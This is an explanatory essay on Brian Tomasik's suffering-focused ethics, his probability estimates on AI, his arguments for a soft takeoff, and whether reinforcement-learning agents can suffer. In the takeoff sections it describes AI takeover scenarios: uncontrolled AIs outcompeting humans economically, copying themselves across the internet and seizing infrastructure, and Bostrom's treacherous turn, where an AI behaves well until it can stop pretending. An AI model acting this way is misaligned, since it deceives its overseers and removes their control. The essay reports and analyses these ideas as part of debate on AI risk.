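# Brian Tomasik on AI takeoff, the value of alignment work and future suffering

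## Tomasik's values and his published table of probabilities

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist and researcher who writes about how to reduce the suffering of animals, people and beings that may exist in the far future. Most of his work appears on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, which he started in 2006. In 2013, after four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank that studies how to reduce suffering in the long run. It is now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, and he still advises it.

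Tomasik's main essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do, is *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He wrote it in May 2014 and last updated it on 3 January 2019. His probabilities come from a shorter page, *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, first published on 14 January 2015, which lists one for each of 36 propositions. About a dozen concern AI, and the rest cover subjects including free will, climate change and quantum mechanics. He thinks a probability is worth publishing even where he has written no argument for it, because it sums up many facts, intuitions and rules of thumb.

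### What Tomasik wants to minimise

Tomasik recalls in *history of this website*, on Essays on Reducing Suffering, that before 2006 he was "a very ordinary utilitarian" with views like those of the philosopher Peter Singer, and thought it a moral priority to create new happy beings. In 2006 he read the philosopher David Pearce on suffering and met a friend who believed that no happiness could outweigh the worst suffering. He came to agree that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of torture.

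Tomasik now describes his ethics with the parliamentary model of moral uncertainty. A person who is drawn to several moral views imagines them as parties in a parliament, each with seats in proportion to the weight the person gives it. Tomasik gives 90% of his altruistic seats to negative utilitarianism focused on extreme suffering and the other 10% to everything else that agents care about, such as happiness, love, knowledge and accomplishment. He says that, judging by his actual choices, a significant portion of the whole parliament is selfish. He also keeps some rules, above all about promises and trust between friends, that he would not break for a better outcome.

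Negative utilitarianism is the view that the moral aim is to minimise suffering. Tomasik's version leans towards a threshold, with small everyday pains hardly mattering and extreme pains being so bad that no amount of pleasure can make up for them. He has proposed consent as one way to find the threshold. Under this test, suffering is beyond compensation if no future benefit would persuade the sufferer to continue. He also judges each moment of experience separately instead of adding up whole lives. His example is a person who lives 80 extremely pleasant years and endures five seconds of torture. By most standards that person has had a very good life, but Tomasik would give the five seconds very high priority.

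Tomasik feels that the badness of an animal's suffering grows roughly with its number of neurons raised to the power 2/5. A human's suffering then matters about 11 times as much as a rat's of comparable intensity, and about 240 times as much as a fruit fly's. He admits that his exponent changes a lot and is sometimes as high as 1, which would make a fruit fly's suffering matter very little. With the lower exponent, the suffering of many simple minds can easily outweigh that of a few complex ones. He judges how conscious a system is mainly by what it does rather than what it is made of, so software can count too.

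### Net suffering, s-risks and control

Several propositions in the table concern "net suffering", a phrase Tomasik uses in an unusual way to mean suffering caused minus suffering prevented. An action that causes 1 unit of suffering and prevents 4 therefore prevents 3 units of net suffering. Happiness is not counted, so a project that created a billion blissful lives and one miserable one, and prevented no suffering, would cause net suffering.

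The phrase "net suffering" is easy to misread. Tomasik's friend Pablo Stafforini gave his own probabilities for the same propositions in *My beliefs* (2015). The two seemed to disagree sharply on whether human colonisation of space would cause net suffering, which Tomasik put at 71% and Stafforini at 1%. Stafforini had taken the question to be whether suffering would outweigh happiness. He wrote that his answer would be 99% if Tomasik meant only that colonisation would add to the suffering that existed before it. Tomasik's current wording is that colonisation "will cause more suffering than it prevents", which rules out the first reading.

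Space colonisation matters to Tomasik because a civilisation that fills the galaxy with sentient beings will in expectation also fill it with a great deal of suffering, especially if the values guiding it are less than perfectly compassionate. This danger is usually called suffering risk, or s-risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use the term for outcomes that would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than Earth has held so far.

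Tomasik sorts futures with AGI by whether humans control it. Controlled AI is AI that some group of humans, good or bad, successfully controls. Uncontrolled AI, which he also calls rogue AI, pursues goals that no human group controls. Neither category is defined by how much suffering follows. A cruel dictator's obedient AGI would count as controlled AI, and an uncontrolled AI might create no sentient beings. Many writers on AI risk think the main harm of losing control would be the loss of humanity's future. That loss is minor to someone who puts 90% of the weight on preventing extreme suffering, and for them it is an open question which kind of future is worse.

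### The table in 2015 and now

In the table's soft takeoff scenario, AI transforms society gradually, through many developers and sectors at once. In a hard takeoff, one AI project rapidly becomes superintelligent, ahead of the rest of the world. A singleton is a single agent or stable coalition that controls the world's future. Whole brain emulation reproduces the workings of a brain in software. Tomasik contrasts it with "de novo" AGI, which engineers would design from scratch.

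Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Under CEV, an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act where those improved wishes agreed, rather than simply obeying people's present wishes.

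Tomasik has revised his page since his friend Stafforini copied the table from it, but the earlier figures survive because Stafforini published them next to his own. Stafforini had put the table in a spreadsheet, deleted the column of answers, sorted the rows alphabetically and filled in his own probabilities before looking at Tomasik's.

| Proposition | Tomasik, 2015 copy | Tomasik, current page |
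|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives through a soft takeoff | 70% | 70% |
| Humans eventually build human-level AGI, if nothing else majorly disrupts civilisation | 90% | 80% |
| A singleton eventually controls Earth | 72% | 72% |
| A government builds the first human-level AGI, if humans build one | 62% | 62% |
| Whole brain emulation comes before de novo AGI, if both are possible | 42% | 30% |
| Humanity's AGI has a design very close to CEV, if humans build AGI | 5% | 0.5% |
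| Human-inspired space colonisation causes net suffering, if it happens | 71% | 72% |
| Human-controlled AGI means less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI (wording changed) | 65% | 52% |
| MIRI reduces net suffering in the far future | no row | 53% |
| The Foundational Research Institute reduces net suffering in the far future | no row | 58% |

Tomasik's figures for a soft takeoff, a singleton and a government-built AGI are the same in both columns. But the government figure assumes that humans build AGI at all, and Tomasik became less sure that they will. Multiplying that figure by the probability that humans build AGI gives the chance that a government builds it first, assuming no other major disruptions. This chance fell from about 56% in 2015 (0.62 × 0.90) to about 50% on the current figures (0.62 × 0.80).

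Tomasik says he changed his estimate for brain emulation after learning more neuroscience, including work on the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*. He concluded that the textbook picture of neurons leaves out huge amounts of activity inside the cells and chemical signalling between them. Single-celled organisms do impressive things without any neurons. This made AGI of any kind look harder to him, which may also explain the fall from 90% to 80%, though he does not make that connection. He saw it as a stronger reason to doubt emulation because programmers have mostly managed without copying biology, much as engineers built aircraft without scanning birds.

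He gives no reason on the page for cutting CEV to a tenth of its earlier figure. The row is narrow because it excludes every other method of teaching an AI human values. It is also a forecast rather than a judgment of CEV's merits, and Tomasik rather liked the idea. In *my donations past and present*, a page on Essays on Reducing Suffering that describes his position as of 2014, he called CEV a step towards the kind of moral compromise that AI should probably aim for.

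### How to read the figures

Tomasik writes that a few of his probabilities are the result of careful thought, but most are "quick intuitive guesses about somewhat vague propositions". He does not mark which are which. He uses numbers only because they are somewhat more specific than words like "probable". A change of one percentage point, as for space colonisation, therefore means almost nothing, and even a change of ten points may reflect a different mood as much as new evidence.

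The "current" table also may not reflect Tomasik's present views. The page's latest known revision date is 6 February 2018, and copies of the current version leave the date line blank. Tomasik explains that a new date on any of his articles means only that he has edited something in it, not that he has reread all of it. He adds that his views change regularly and sometimes change back. The table still uses the name Foundational Research Institute, which suggests that he has not gone through it row by row for some years. No version between the earlier and current ones has been found, so we can't tell when the control figure fell or whether it fell in one step.

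That figure is the most interesting one, and its two values answer different questions. In 2015 Tomasik gave a 65% chance that controlled AGI would mean less expected suffering, as judged by the beliefs he would hold after thinking about the problem for another ten years. He was forecasting his own later verdict. The current page drops the ten years and gives a 52% chance that AGI under human control would "in expectation" lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI, which leaves unclear whose expectation he means. An expected value already averages over a person's uncertainty, so attaching a probability to one only makes sense if some better-informed judge does the averaging, and the old wording named that judge. A person could give different answers to the two questions without changing their mind. The 13-point drop shows that Tomasik became less confident in something close to the original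 claim, but not how much less confident.

The drop seems to reflect a general loss of confidence about long-run effects more than a discovery about AI in particular. Eight propositions about whether something raises or lowers suffering appear in both versions of the table, and Tomasik moved towards even odds on six of them. Besides the control figure, his figures for climate change and for effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, both went from 60% to 50%. His figure for electing more liberal politicians went from 57% to 52%, for faster technological innovation from 55% to 50%, and for faster economic growth from 43% to 47%. Crop cultivation stayed at 50%, and only space colonisation moved a little away from even odds. The wording of some of these rows also changed slightly.

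Magnus Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, cites the 52% as a near-even view, in contrast to the common assumption that a future under human control would obviously be far better. That reading is fair, but near-even odds don't mean that the choice hardly matters. The figure covers only the direction of the difference, and Tomasik's table has no column for its size. If control had a 52% chance of preventing 1 unit of suffering and a 48% chance of adding 2 units, it would probably help but would still raise expected suffering by 0.44 units.

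Tomasik's table also doesn't show how firmly he holds each number. Stafforini added a column for that in *My beliefs, updated*, a revision from November 2020. He rated his 60% for a soft takeoff as fairly likely to change with more thought, and his 5% on the control question as fairly stable. He had also given 5% in 2015, when the question was worded the same way, compared with Tomasik's 65%. The gap comes largely from a disagreement over whether an uncontrolled AI would create anything that suffers.

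Tomasik writes that even if the whole effective altruism movement cared only about suffering, he might put no more than 60% to 65% on its reducing suffering in the far future, because the long-run effects of any action are so hard to predict. By that standard, the 58% he gives in his table to the institute he helped found is close to the most he would give anyone. The 53% he gives MIRI is much weaker support, and he reached it after years of changing his mind about the group. In 2009 he gave it money earmarked for a project on suffering, in 2010 and 2011 he feared that donations to it might do harm, and by 2014 he was recommending it again.

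His own giving reflects the same doubt. In a note from June 2022 that Vasco Grilo reproduced in *Brian Tomasik on charity* (2024), Tomasik ranked the Center for Reducing Suffering, which he advises, and the Center on Long-Term Risk as the best places to donate for reducing expected suffering over the long run. He added that it is difficult to know whether one's impact through such work is good on balance, and that he planned to give his own money over time to charities that work mainly on animal welfare.

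## Takeoff speed, timelines and takeover

Before Tomasik came to put 70% on a soft takeoff, he leaned for a long time towards Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of a hard takeoff, driven by an AI that improves itself. Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, argued against this picture, nicknamed "foom", in a series of blog posts with Yudkowsky that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Tomasik admits in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay that he sided with Yudkowsky out of respect for his opinions and had not thought closely about the details.

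### The change of mind in 2014

In early 2014 a friend pointed out to Tomasik that human-level minds need a lot of computing power. If hardware limits progress, AI should advance slowly, and new methods should spread through society before any one team gets far ahead. After reading more of the AI literature, Tomasik concluded that the friend was probably right. He thinks hardware would limit even a perfect algorithm for intelligence. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal general agent. Most AI researchers think even its computable version won't lead to AGI, because running it would take an astronomical amount of computation.

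The history of AI supported the same conclusion, since almost every advance had come in small steps. Tomasik also found an argument from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall fairly convincing. Hall argued that an AI that tried to become a world power by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of 7 billion people and all their resources and machinery. It would do better to specialise and sell its services, as most ambitious people do.

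Tomasik suspected that experience of building software made people more sceptical of a hard takeoff. In Reducing Suffering's *Predictions AGI takeoff speed vs years worked commercial software* (2014), he plotted the views of 23 people, himself included, against their years in the industry. The more experienced people tended to expect a softer takeoff. Tomasik acknowledged that this is weak evidence, because he mostly chose people whose views he already knew. There are also clear exceptions. Bill Gates, whom he credited with about 20 years of experience, largely agreed with those who feared a fast takeoff, while Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, thought a sudden jump very unlikely. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy objected that people can be too close to a technology to see where it is going.

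### Why self-improvement might not explode

The usual argument for a hard takeoff is that AI progress will feed on itself once AI can do AI research. Tomasik puts this in two equations, where I is the intelligence of AI systems and t is time in years. While humans build the AI, their engineering ability c stays roughly constant and intelligence grows in a straight line:

dI/dt = c, so I(t) = I₀ + ct

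Once AI improves itself, the rate of growth depends on how intelligent it already is, and growth becomes exponential:

dI/dt = kI, so I(t) = I₀eᵏᵗ

I₀ is the starting level, and k measures how well AI turns its intelligence into further improvement. Tomasik replies that the constants matter. Suppose AI starts at 100 on an arbitrary scale, human engineers would add 10 points a year, and k is 0.05.

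| Years after the start | Humans improve the AI | AI improves itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 165 |
| 25 | 350 | 349 |
| 50 | 600 | 1,218 |

The self-improving AI adds only 5 points a year at first. It takes about 14 years to reach the human rate of 10 points a year and about 25 years to overtake the human-built AI. With a k of 0.5, it would add 50 points a year at first and lead from the start. The equations allow both outcomes, so the argument depends on whether kI₀ exceeds c when AI takes over the research.

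Tomasik gives a reason to think k could be small. Today's engineers are improving something far less intelligent than they are, which is usually easier than improving something as intelligent as oneself. He compares AI to a company that can copy the market leader's designs while it catches up. A human-level AI would have nothing more intelligent to copy.

He also doubts that growth would stay proportional to intelligence, because the remaining problems may get harder. Hanson gives the example of chip design, where computers made engineers far more productive, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did not speed up because the design work got harder too. Work is also hard to divide among many machines, and the parts of a system that can't improve hold back the rest.

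More recent work takes these objections into account. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models what happens after AI automates AI research, with separate estimates for the returns to software research, the diminishing returns to parallel work and the distance to the limits of software. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* studies a takeoff over months to years, driven mainly by more efficient use of computing power. That weakens the friend's argument from 2014, because a shortage of hardware slows AI less if better software can get much more out of the same chips.

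Tomasik concedes that an AI's speed and its ability to copy itself are perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to humans. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person could do a century of thinking in under four days, though real progress would be slower because experiments would not speed up to match. He also guessed that 10 to 50 times more funding would make AI research at least 10 times faster, which would fit a decade of progress into a year.

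Tomasik answers that any rich and technically advanced group not too far behind could use the same advantages, so one project would not necessarily take over the world. People would also have help from AI systems slightly below the human level. He points to the "flash crash" of 2010, when an automatic circuit breaker stopped a fall in share prices that was too fast for people to follow. His answer is a good reply to the idea that one project would win, but a much weaker reply to the idea that events would move too fast for humans, since all the projects could speed up together.

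### Replies to Bostrom

A few weeks after writing about the intelligence explosion, Tomasik learned that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed much of the same material in *Superintelligence* (2014), even using the same symbols in his equations. Bostrom thought an explosion was likely. Tomasik answered six of his arguments but granted that Bostrom might be right.

Bostrom suggests that AI may be missing one key insight that would bring dramatic progress. Tomasik could find little precedent for this. The most important advances in machine learning might halve the error rate, which is commercially valuable but nowhere near enough to take over the world. The closest precedent he could think of was nuclear weapons, which he suspects are an outlier. Bostrom adds that people might not notice a system's progress until it crosses some threshold. Tomasik calls this absurd, because developers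 measure performance constantly.

His best reply is to Bostrom's example of an AI that learns to read with understanding and then absorbs everything on the internet. Tomasik doubts that an AI would gain this ability all at once. An AI that read like a six-year-old would come before one that read like a ten-year-old, and its owners would already have given it the internet, because even a modest improvement can win customers. This is close to what happened. As *The Scaling Hypothesis* recounts, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on internet text in 2020, when AI was still far from human-level in most respects.

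Bostrom also expects a surge of money and researchers once AI reaches human level. Tomasik thinks the surge would start earlier, because companies and militaries would not ignore an AI that was almost at that level. Even 50 times more hardware would only turn one human-level AI into 50, and new recruits would need years of experience before they could do leading work. The point about recruits fails if the new researchers are copies of the AI, which need no extra training.

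Tomasik gives the same reply as above to the argument that growth becomes exponential once AI does most of its own improvement. He adds that the world economy also builds on its own growth without exploding.

Bostrom's remaining argument is that one project could advance faster than the rest of the world because most of the world's researchers are not working on that project's system. Tomasik responds with the example of Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. About 15 people built it over roughly four years, using tools that millions of others had developed. An AI able to take over the world would require a much bigger advance. He thinks the two camps disagree largely about how many people that advance would take.

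Tomasik finds it harder to dismiss Yudkowsky's argument that the brains of a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost identical compared with the whole range of possible minds. A small change in design might therefore take AI from the bottom of the human range to well beyond the top. Tomasik accepts that small changes to a brain can make a huge difference to behaviour. But he says people using ordinary software already achieve far more than Einstein could with pencil and paper, so human-level AI would arrive in a world that had been getting more capable for decades.

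Søren Elverlin, who runs an online reading group on AI safety, gave a video presentation responding to Tomasik's replies to Bostrom. Tomasik says he agrees with some of Elverlin's points and disagrees with others, but he doesn't say which.

### Speed, arrival and control

Tomasik has separate views on whether AI takeoff will be fast, whether it will come early and whether humans will lose control, though people often treat these as one prediction.

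Tomasik expects the move from human-level AI to AI much smarter than all of humanity combined to take at least years, and perhaps decades. He thinks a takeoff of months, days or hours is improbable unless, say, an AI got control of nuclear weapons. A takeoff of a few years, which AGI researcher Ben Goertzel calls "semi-hard", would still feel fast to most people. Tomasik suggests that duration may matter less than whether a few developers or society as a whole decides how AI turns out. A slow takeoff could still leave most of the decisions to a few companies.

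Tomasik gives about a 75% chance that humans will build human-level AI within roughly 300 years. This assumes no major disasters and sets aside anthropic considerations, which are arguments about what people can infer from their own existence. His median estimate is about 90 years, and he would be surprised to see human-level AGI in under 50. He doubts it will arrive at a single moment, because machines are already superhuman at some tasks and hopeless at others. He also warns that software estimates are often wrong by a factor of 2 and sometimes by a factor of 4 or more. If his median is off by a factor of 4, the actual figure could be about 22 years or 360.

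Tomasik expects that many uncontrolled AIs would win "softly though inexorably". He models this on the world economy, which no one person directs and which uses its own output to build better tools. Machines might first become useful trading partners. They would then put people out of business by producing more, use their wealth to gain political influence, and end up in control. He compares this to an invasive species displacing a native one. He also thinks a merely human-level AI might take over by copying itself across the internet and seizing infrastructure, and he finds this more plausible than rapid self-improvement.

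Tomasik wrote two fictional histories in which machines displace humans without any sudden jump. He meant them to make slow change easier to picture, and he expects most of the details to be wrong. In the first, armies have robots with roughly the abilities of mammals by 2065, China defeats the United States in a robot war in 2085, and by 2100 the world moves too fast for humans to take part. In the second, digital assistants match human assistants by 2065 and run most of the world by 2110.

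Tomasik thinks a slow takeoff generally makes human control more likely, because people have more time to find and fix mistakes. But it does not rule out what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, when an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Tomasik thinks this may be the biggest problem for ordinary methods of giving AI good values, since a small update could trigger the turn without researchers noticing. He puts the odds that losing control would also mean more suffering at close to even.

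### The forecasts and events up to 2026

Tomasik's last known dated statements on these subjects are from 2019, in the essay and in a correction to his chart. He may have said more since then in online comments, and he might not defend all of these forecasts today.

Public concern about AI came sooner than Tomasik forecast. In May 2014 he expected people to debate AI policy heavily in the coming decades. In February 2015 he added that the wave of publicity after Bostrom's book had come "far sooner than I imagined it would". He had also guessed that AGI safety would become a mainstream political topic in 25 to 50 years, or between 2039 and 2064 if he was counting from 2014. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety, where more than two dozen countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

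However, the public could start worrying about AGI risk sooner than Tomasik expected and still have less time to prepare. The *Summary of my beliefs* page on Issa Rice's wiki has a version of Tomasik's table, which includes the proposition that debate about AGI risk will be as mainstream as global warming was in 2015 at least ten years before human-level AGI. If that AGI arrived in 2034, the debate would have had to reach that level by 2024 for the proposition to hold.

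His technical doubts have held up less well. He wrote that AI seemed to largely lack common sense and the ability to plan in complex worlds, and that scaling up deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, would not supply them. He was partly right about the method, since developers did not rely on reinforcement learning alone. They first trained very large networks to predict text and then used reinforcement learning to improve them. Tomasik had considered a small version of this in a footnote about teaching an AI to be funny. He suggested starting with a simple language model so that the AI's speech would be mostly coherent, but thought this would turn a test of general intelligence into a narrow problem. With far more text and computing power, the same basic combination produced systems with very broad abilities.

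According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI can often complete very large software engineering tasks when the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. The post gives a little under a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, about double the earlier estimate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts that AI will do almost all AI research by around 2032, about 18 years after Tomasik first published his essay. Both milestones would be very surprising if human-level AGI were still most of a century away, though neither is quite the same as AGI.

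Other forecasts of AGI itself are also much earlier than Tomasik's. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. Tomasik's median is 2104 if he was counting from 2014, or 2109 if he was counting from 2019. If AGI arrived in 2034, his 90-year median, counted from 2014, would be more than four times too long.

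Many specialists made the same kind of mistake. Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Experts still disagree widely. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, while a combination of two forecasting markets gave a 50% chance by 2030. Tomasik's median would not have looked strange beside the 2116 date. AI's performance since then is a better reason to reject his median than the number of people who disagree with it.

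None of this settles how fast the takeoff will be, because timelines are about when AI reaches the human level, while takeoff speed is about how long it then takes to go far beyond it. Bostrom thought AI might take up to a century to reach the human level and then very little time to go far beyond it. Human-level AI could also arrive early and then improve slowly because hardware and experiments hold it back. METR presents its model as a forecast of timelines, not takeoff.

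Tomasik thought general intelligence would be both slow to reach and slow to improve, because it would need a lot of detailed engineering and several conceptual advances. If general intelligence arrives early, this part of his case for a soft takeoff is weaker. His argument that useful AI would spread before it reached the human level has held up better. Companies sold AI systems that were still unreliable at many ordinary tasks, and each new version gave people some warning of the next.

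Tomasik also accepted that early work on AGI safety matters most if AGI comes earlier and takes off harder than people expect, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. He still preferred to plan mainly for the futures he thought likely. Early AGI now looks much more likely than it did to him in 2019, even if a hard takeoff doesn't.

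## Whether artificial agents can suffer

Tomasik doesn't expect suffering on Earth to end if an uncontrolled AI replaces all living things with machines, because he thinks software can matter morally too. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), he argued that even some programs of the time deserved a very small amount of moral concern.

In Reducing Suffering's *Do Video Game Characters Matter Morally?*, Tomasik recalls that he thought it was crazy when a friend suggested in 2009 that fairly simple computer scripts might matter. He changed his mind over the next five years, as he learned more neuroscience and stopped believing that consciousness is either fully present or fully absent.

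### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that learns which actions bring the most reward in total. It is always in some state, such as a position in a maze. It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a number that can be positive, negative or zero.

Many agents learn by predicting their future reward and correcting the prediction after each step. The size of the correction depends on the prediction error, δ:

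δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V(s) is the future reward it predicted from its old state, and V(s′) is the future reward it predicts from its new state. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The error is positive when things went better than the agent predicted and negative when they went worse.

Tomasik wrote a small example program for a companion essay on Reducing Suffering. An agent starts at one end of a pavement with ten positions and gets a reward of 10 when it reaches home at the other end. The discount factor is 0.95 and every prediction starts at 0. The program keeps separate predictions for going left and going right, but the arithmetic is the same as above.

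When the agent first steps into its home, the error is 10 + 0.95 × 0 − 0 = 10. The program then raises its prediction for that step by about 2% of the error, to 0.21. On the second walk, the step before that one brings no reward but leads to a position with a prediction of 0.21, so its error is 0 + 0.95 × 0.21 − 0, or about 0.2, and its prediction also rises slightly. In this way the predictions spread back along the pavement. The agent's first walk home took 109 steps and its tenth took nine, the fewest possible.

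If the agent learned to predict the full reward of 10 for getting home, receiving that reward would produce an error of 0, and receiving nothing would produce an error of −10.

### From animal brains to programs

Animal brains seem to do a similar subtraction. Short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain closely track δ, rising when a reward is better than the animal expected and falling when an expected reward doesn't come. Tomasik concludes that these programs have a very simple form of an important part of animal minds. He is more cautious in the companion essay, where he quotes a review that found only a few dopamine neurons with the right kind of signal, so brains may learn from rewards by a somewhat different method.

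An operation such as addition doesn't matter morally just because people and computers can both do it. Tomasik thinks reward learning is different because it gives an agent goals, so things can go well or badly for the agent. But learning is not the same as pleasure. Once an animal has learned that a signal predicts food, its dopamine spikes at the signal rather than at the food, although most of the pleasure comes from eating. Tomasik's best guess is that pleasure and pain occur when the brain broadcasts the reward r, rather than when it calculates the prediction error δ.

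This guess weakens his argument, because the best evidence that programs resemble brains is about δ. In a simple program, r is just a number the programmer supplies, with few of the effects that eating has on an animal. Tomasik accepts that the "reward experience" of such agents is barebones.

He also doubts that an agent has to learn in order to matter. People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine and become worse at learning from rewards, but nobody thinks they matter less. Tomasik therefore extends some concern to programs that pursue goals by fixed rules. Today's language models usually learn from rewards during training and then stay fixed while people use them. By his reasoning, they would not lose any moral importance they had just because training ended.

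The other main premise is that sentience, or conscious experience, comes in degrees. Brains vary gradually across the animal kingdom, and neuroscientists have found no species at which brains suddenly start to work differently. If consciousness had appeared all at once, two completely unconscious parents would at some point have had a fully conscious child.

Tomasik also imagines a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. It picks the reading furthest from normal, sends it to the rest of its program, stores it in memory and reports it on request. The robot roughly fits global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Tomasik thinks the robot is marginally sentient, though most people would say that such a simple robot isn't sentient at all.

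The evolutionary argument is a good reason to doubt that there was a sudden jump to sentience among animals, but a much weaker reason to think that very simple programs are sentient at all. Flight also evolved gradually, and worms still can't fly even slightly. The robot can also support the opposite conclusion, that global workspace theory leaves out something essential.

Tomasik has a second argument for people who think consciousness is all or nothing. They should give some probability to a program being conscious unless they are certain it isn't. In a calculation of expected value, a one-in-a-billion chance that a program is fully conscious has the same effect as certainty that it is a billionth as conscious. But a better theory of consciousness could later reduce the chance to almost nothing. Some people think consciousness depends on the chemistry of living brains, which leaves little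 room for conscious software. Tomasik finds that view the least plausible.

### How much present agents matter

Both arguments show at most that a program's moral weight is above zero, so their practical importance depends on how large that weight is. Tomasik suggested that a fruit fly, with its 100,000 neurons, might matter thousands of times more than a simple agent for each learning update, though he admitted he had made up the ratio. But computers can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, and his own laptop ran the pavement program at about 18,000 a second. He concluded that all the reinforcement learning on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. Since the world has around ten billion billion insects, he thought their welfare was a far greater concern.

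Tomasik compared most video game characters to plants, and thought that a few very elaborate ones might approach the simplest insects. He treats a character's suffering as severe for the character, because it would give up almost anything to avoid being shot if it could understand the choice. He gives that suffering a low weight because the character is so simple.

The order of these steps matters a great deal to someone who gives priority to extreme suffering. Suppose suffering counts only above a level of 10, and a character suffers at a level of 50 but has a moral weight of 0.001. Tomasik checks the level first, so the character counts and adds 0.05 to the total. A billion such characters add 50 million. If he applied the weight first, each character's suffering would come to 0.05, which is below the threshold, so none of them would count, however many there were.

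Drawing on the "Three Rs" of animal research, Tomasik recommends that researchers replace reinforcement learning with methods that look less like emotional experience, reduce the number of agents, and refine the training to make it more humane. They could use rewards instead of punishments and avoid connecting agents to more advanced mental functions. Game designers could train characters before release, so that they no longer learn during play, or limit how much a character can endure before it faints.

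He expected most of the harm to come from ordinary training rather than from people abusing robots. He also worried that the public would overlook this harm, because it is hard to sympathise with software that has no face. In the paper he said it was hard to imagine a charity called "People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners" raising money for such programs. His paper inspired Daniel Filan, Buck Shlegeris, Jan Leike, Mayank Daswani and others to found a real group of that name, according to the online entry *People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners*.

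### Punishments and smaller rewards

Tomasik himself raised a problem with the advice to use rewards instead of punishments. In one of his examples, a program learning to balance a pole receives 0 while the pole is nearly upright, −1 when it tilts a little and −1,000 when it falls. Adding 1,001 to each number changes the rewards to 1,001, 1,000 and 1, so the program never receives a negative reward.

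If each run has a fixed number of steps T, adding a constant c to every reward raises every possible total by the same amount:

Σ(rₜ + c) = Σrₜ + Tc

In a run of 100 steps, every strategy gains exactly 100,100 points, so the best strategy stays the best. It also stays the best in a task that never ends, if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, adding 1 to every reward eventually raises every prediction by 20. The prediction error is then the same as before, because the changes cancel out (1 + 0.95 × 20 − 20 = 0). So neither the agent's behaviour nor its prediction errors can show whether it is escaping pain or collecting pleasure.

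Tomasik considered whether the agent would rather stop existing. If it could end its own run, and a finished run counted as 0, an agent with only negative rewards would stop as soon as possible and one with positive rewards would continue. But he noted that he would still feel the difference between pain and pleasure even if he knew exactly when he would die, and that a simple agent has no concept of death.

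He preferred a test based on avoiding and seeking. Injury has to be unpleasant, because an animal that enjoyed healing would injure itself to get more of it. Animals may also have separate systems for the two kinds of motivation. One model links dopamine to seeking rewards and serotonin to avoiding harm, whereas a standard artificial agent has a single reward number. The test doesn't work well for the pole-balancing program, which could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one.

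He eventually answered that a simple agent may not fit the idea of happiness or suffering very well. In the companion essay he compares happiness to a chair, suffering to a table and the agent to a tree stump. A stump is more like a table if it has a tablecloth on it and more like a chair if someone sits on it, but a bare stump is not much like either. In people, happiness and suffering involve many responses at once, which makes them much easier to tell apart.

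This is a reasonable answer, but it undermines his advice to replace punishments with rewards. If the sign of the number doesn't determine whether an agent suffers, making every number positive may not reduce suffering. Tomasik saw this difficulty and urged caution about running vast numbers of agents even when all their rewards are positive.

### What people decide to care about

The stump comparison reflects Tomasik's view of consciousness. He thinks physics is all there is, and that "conscious" is a label people put on some physical processes and not others, much as they see faces in clouds. In his view, facts about a program matter, such as whether it learns, plans or monitors itself, but even people who knew all those facts would have to decide how much the program resembles a suffering mind and how much they care about the resemblance.

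Stafforini calls this position "radically subjectivist". He expects an uncontrolled AGI to produce no suffering, and a human-controlled one to produce some suffering and much more happiness. If he is right, human control can only add suffering, which is why he gave 5% where Tomasik gave 65%. He thinks Tomasik arrives at 65% by treating goal-directed systems as sentient when they only resemble sentient beings.

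In their tables from 2015, Tomasik was 96% confident that there are no objective moral truths, while Stafforini was 20% confident. Tomasik also gave 30% of his concern about suffering to frustrated preferences and 70% to felt experience, while Stafforini gave 99% to felt experience. Tomasik might therefore care somewhat about a program that fails to reach its goal, even if the program feels nothing.

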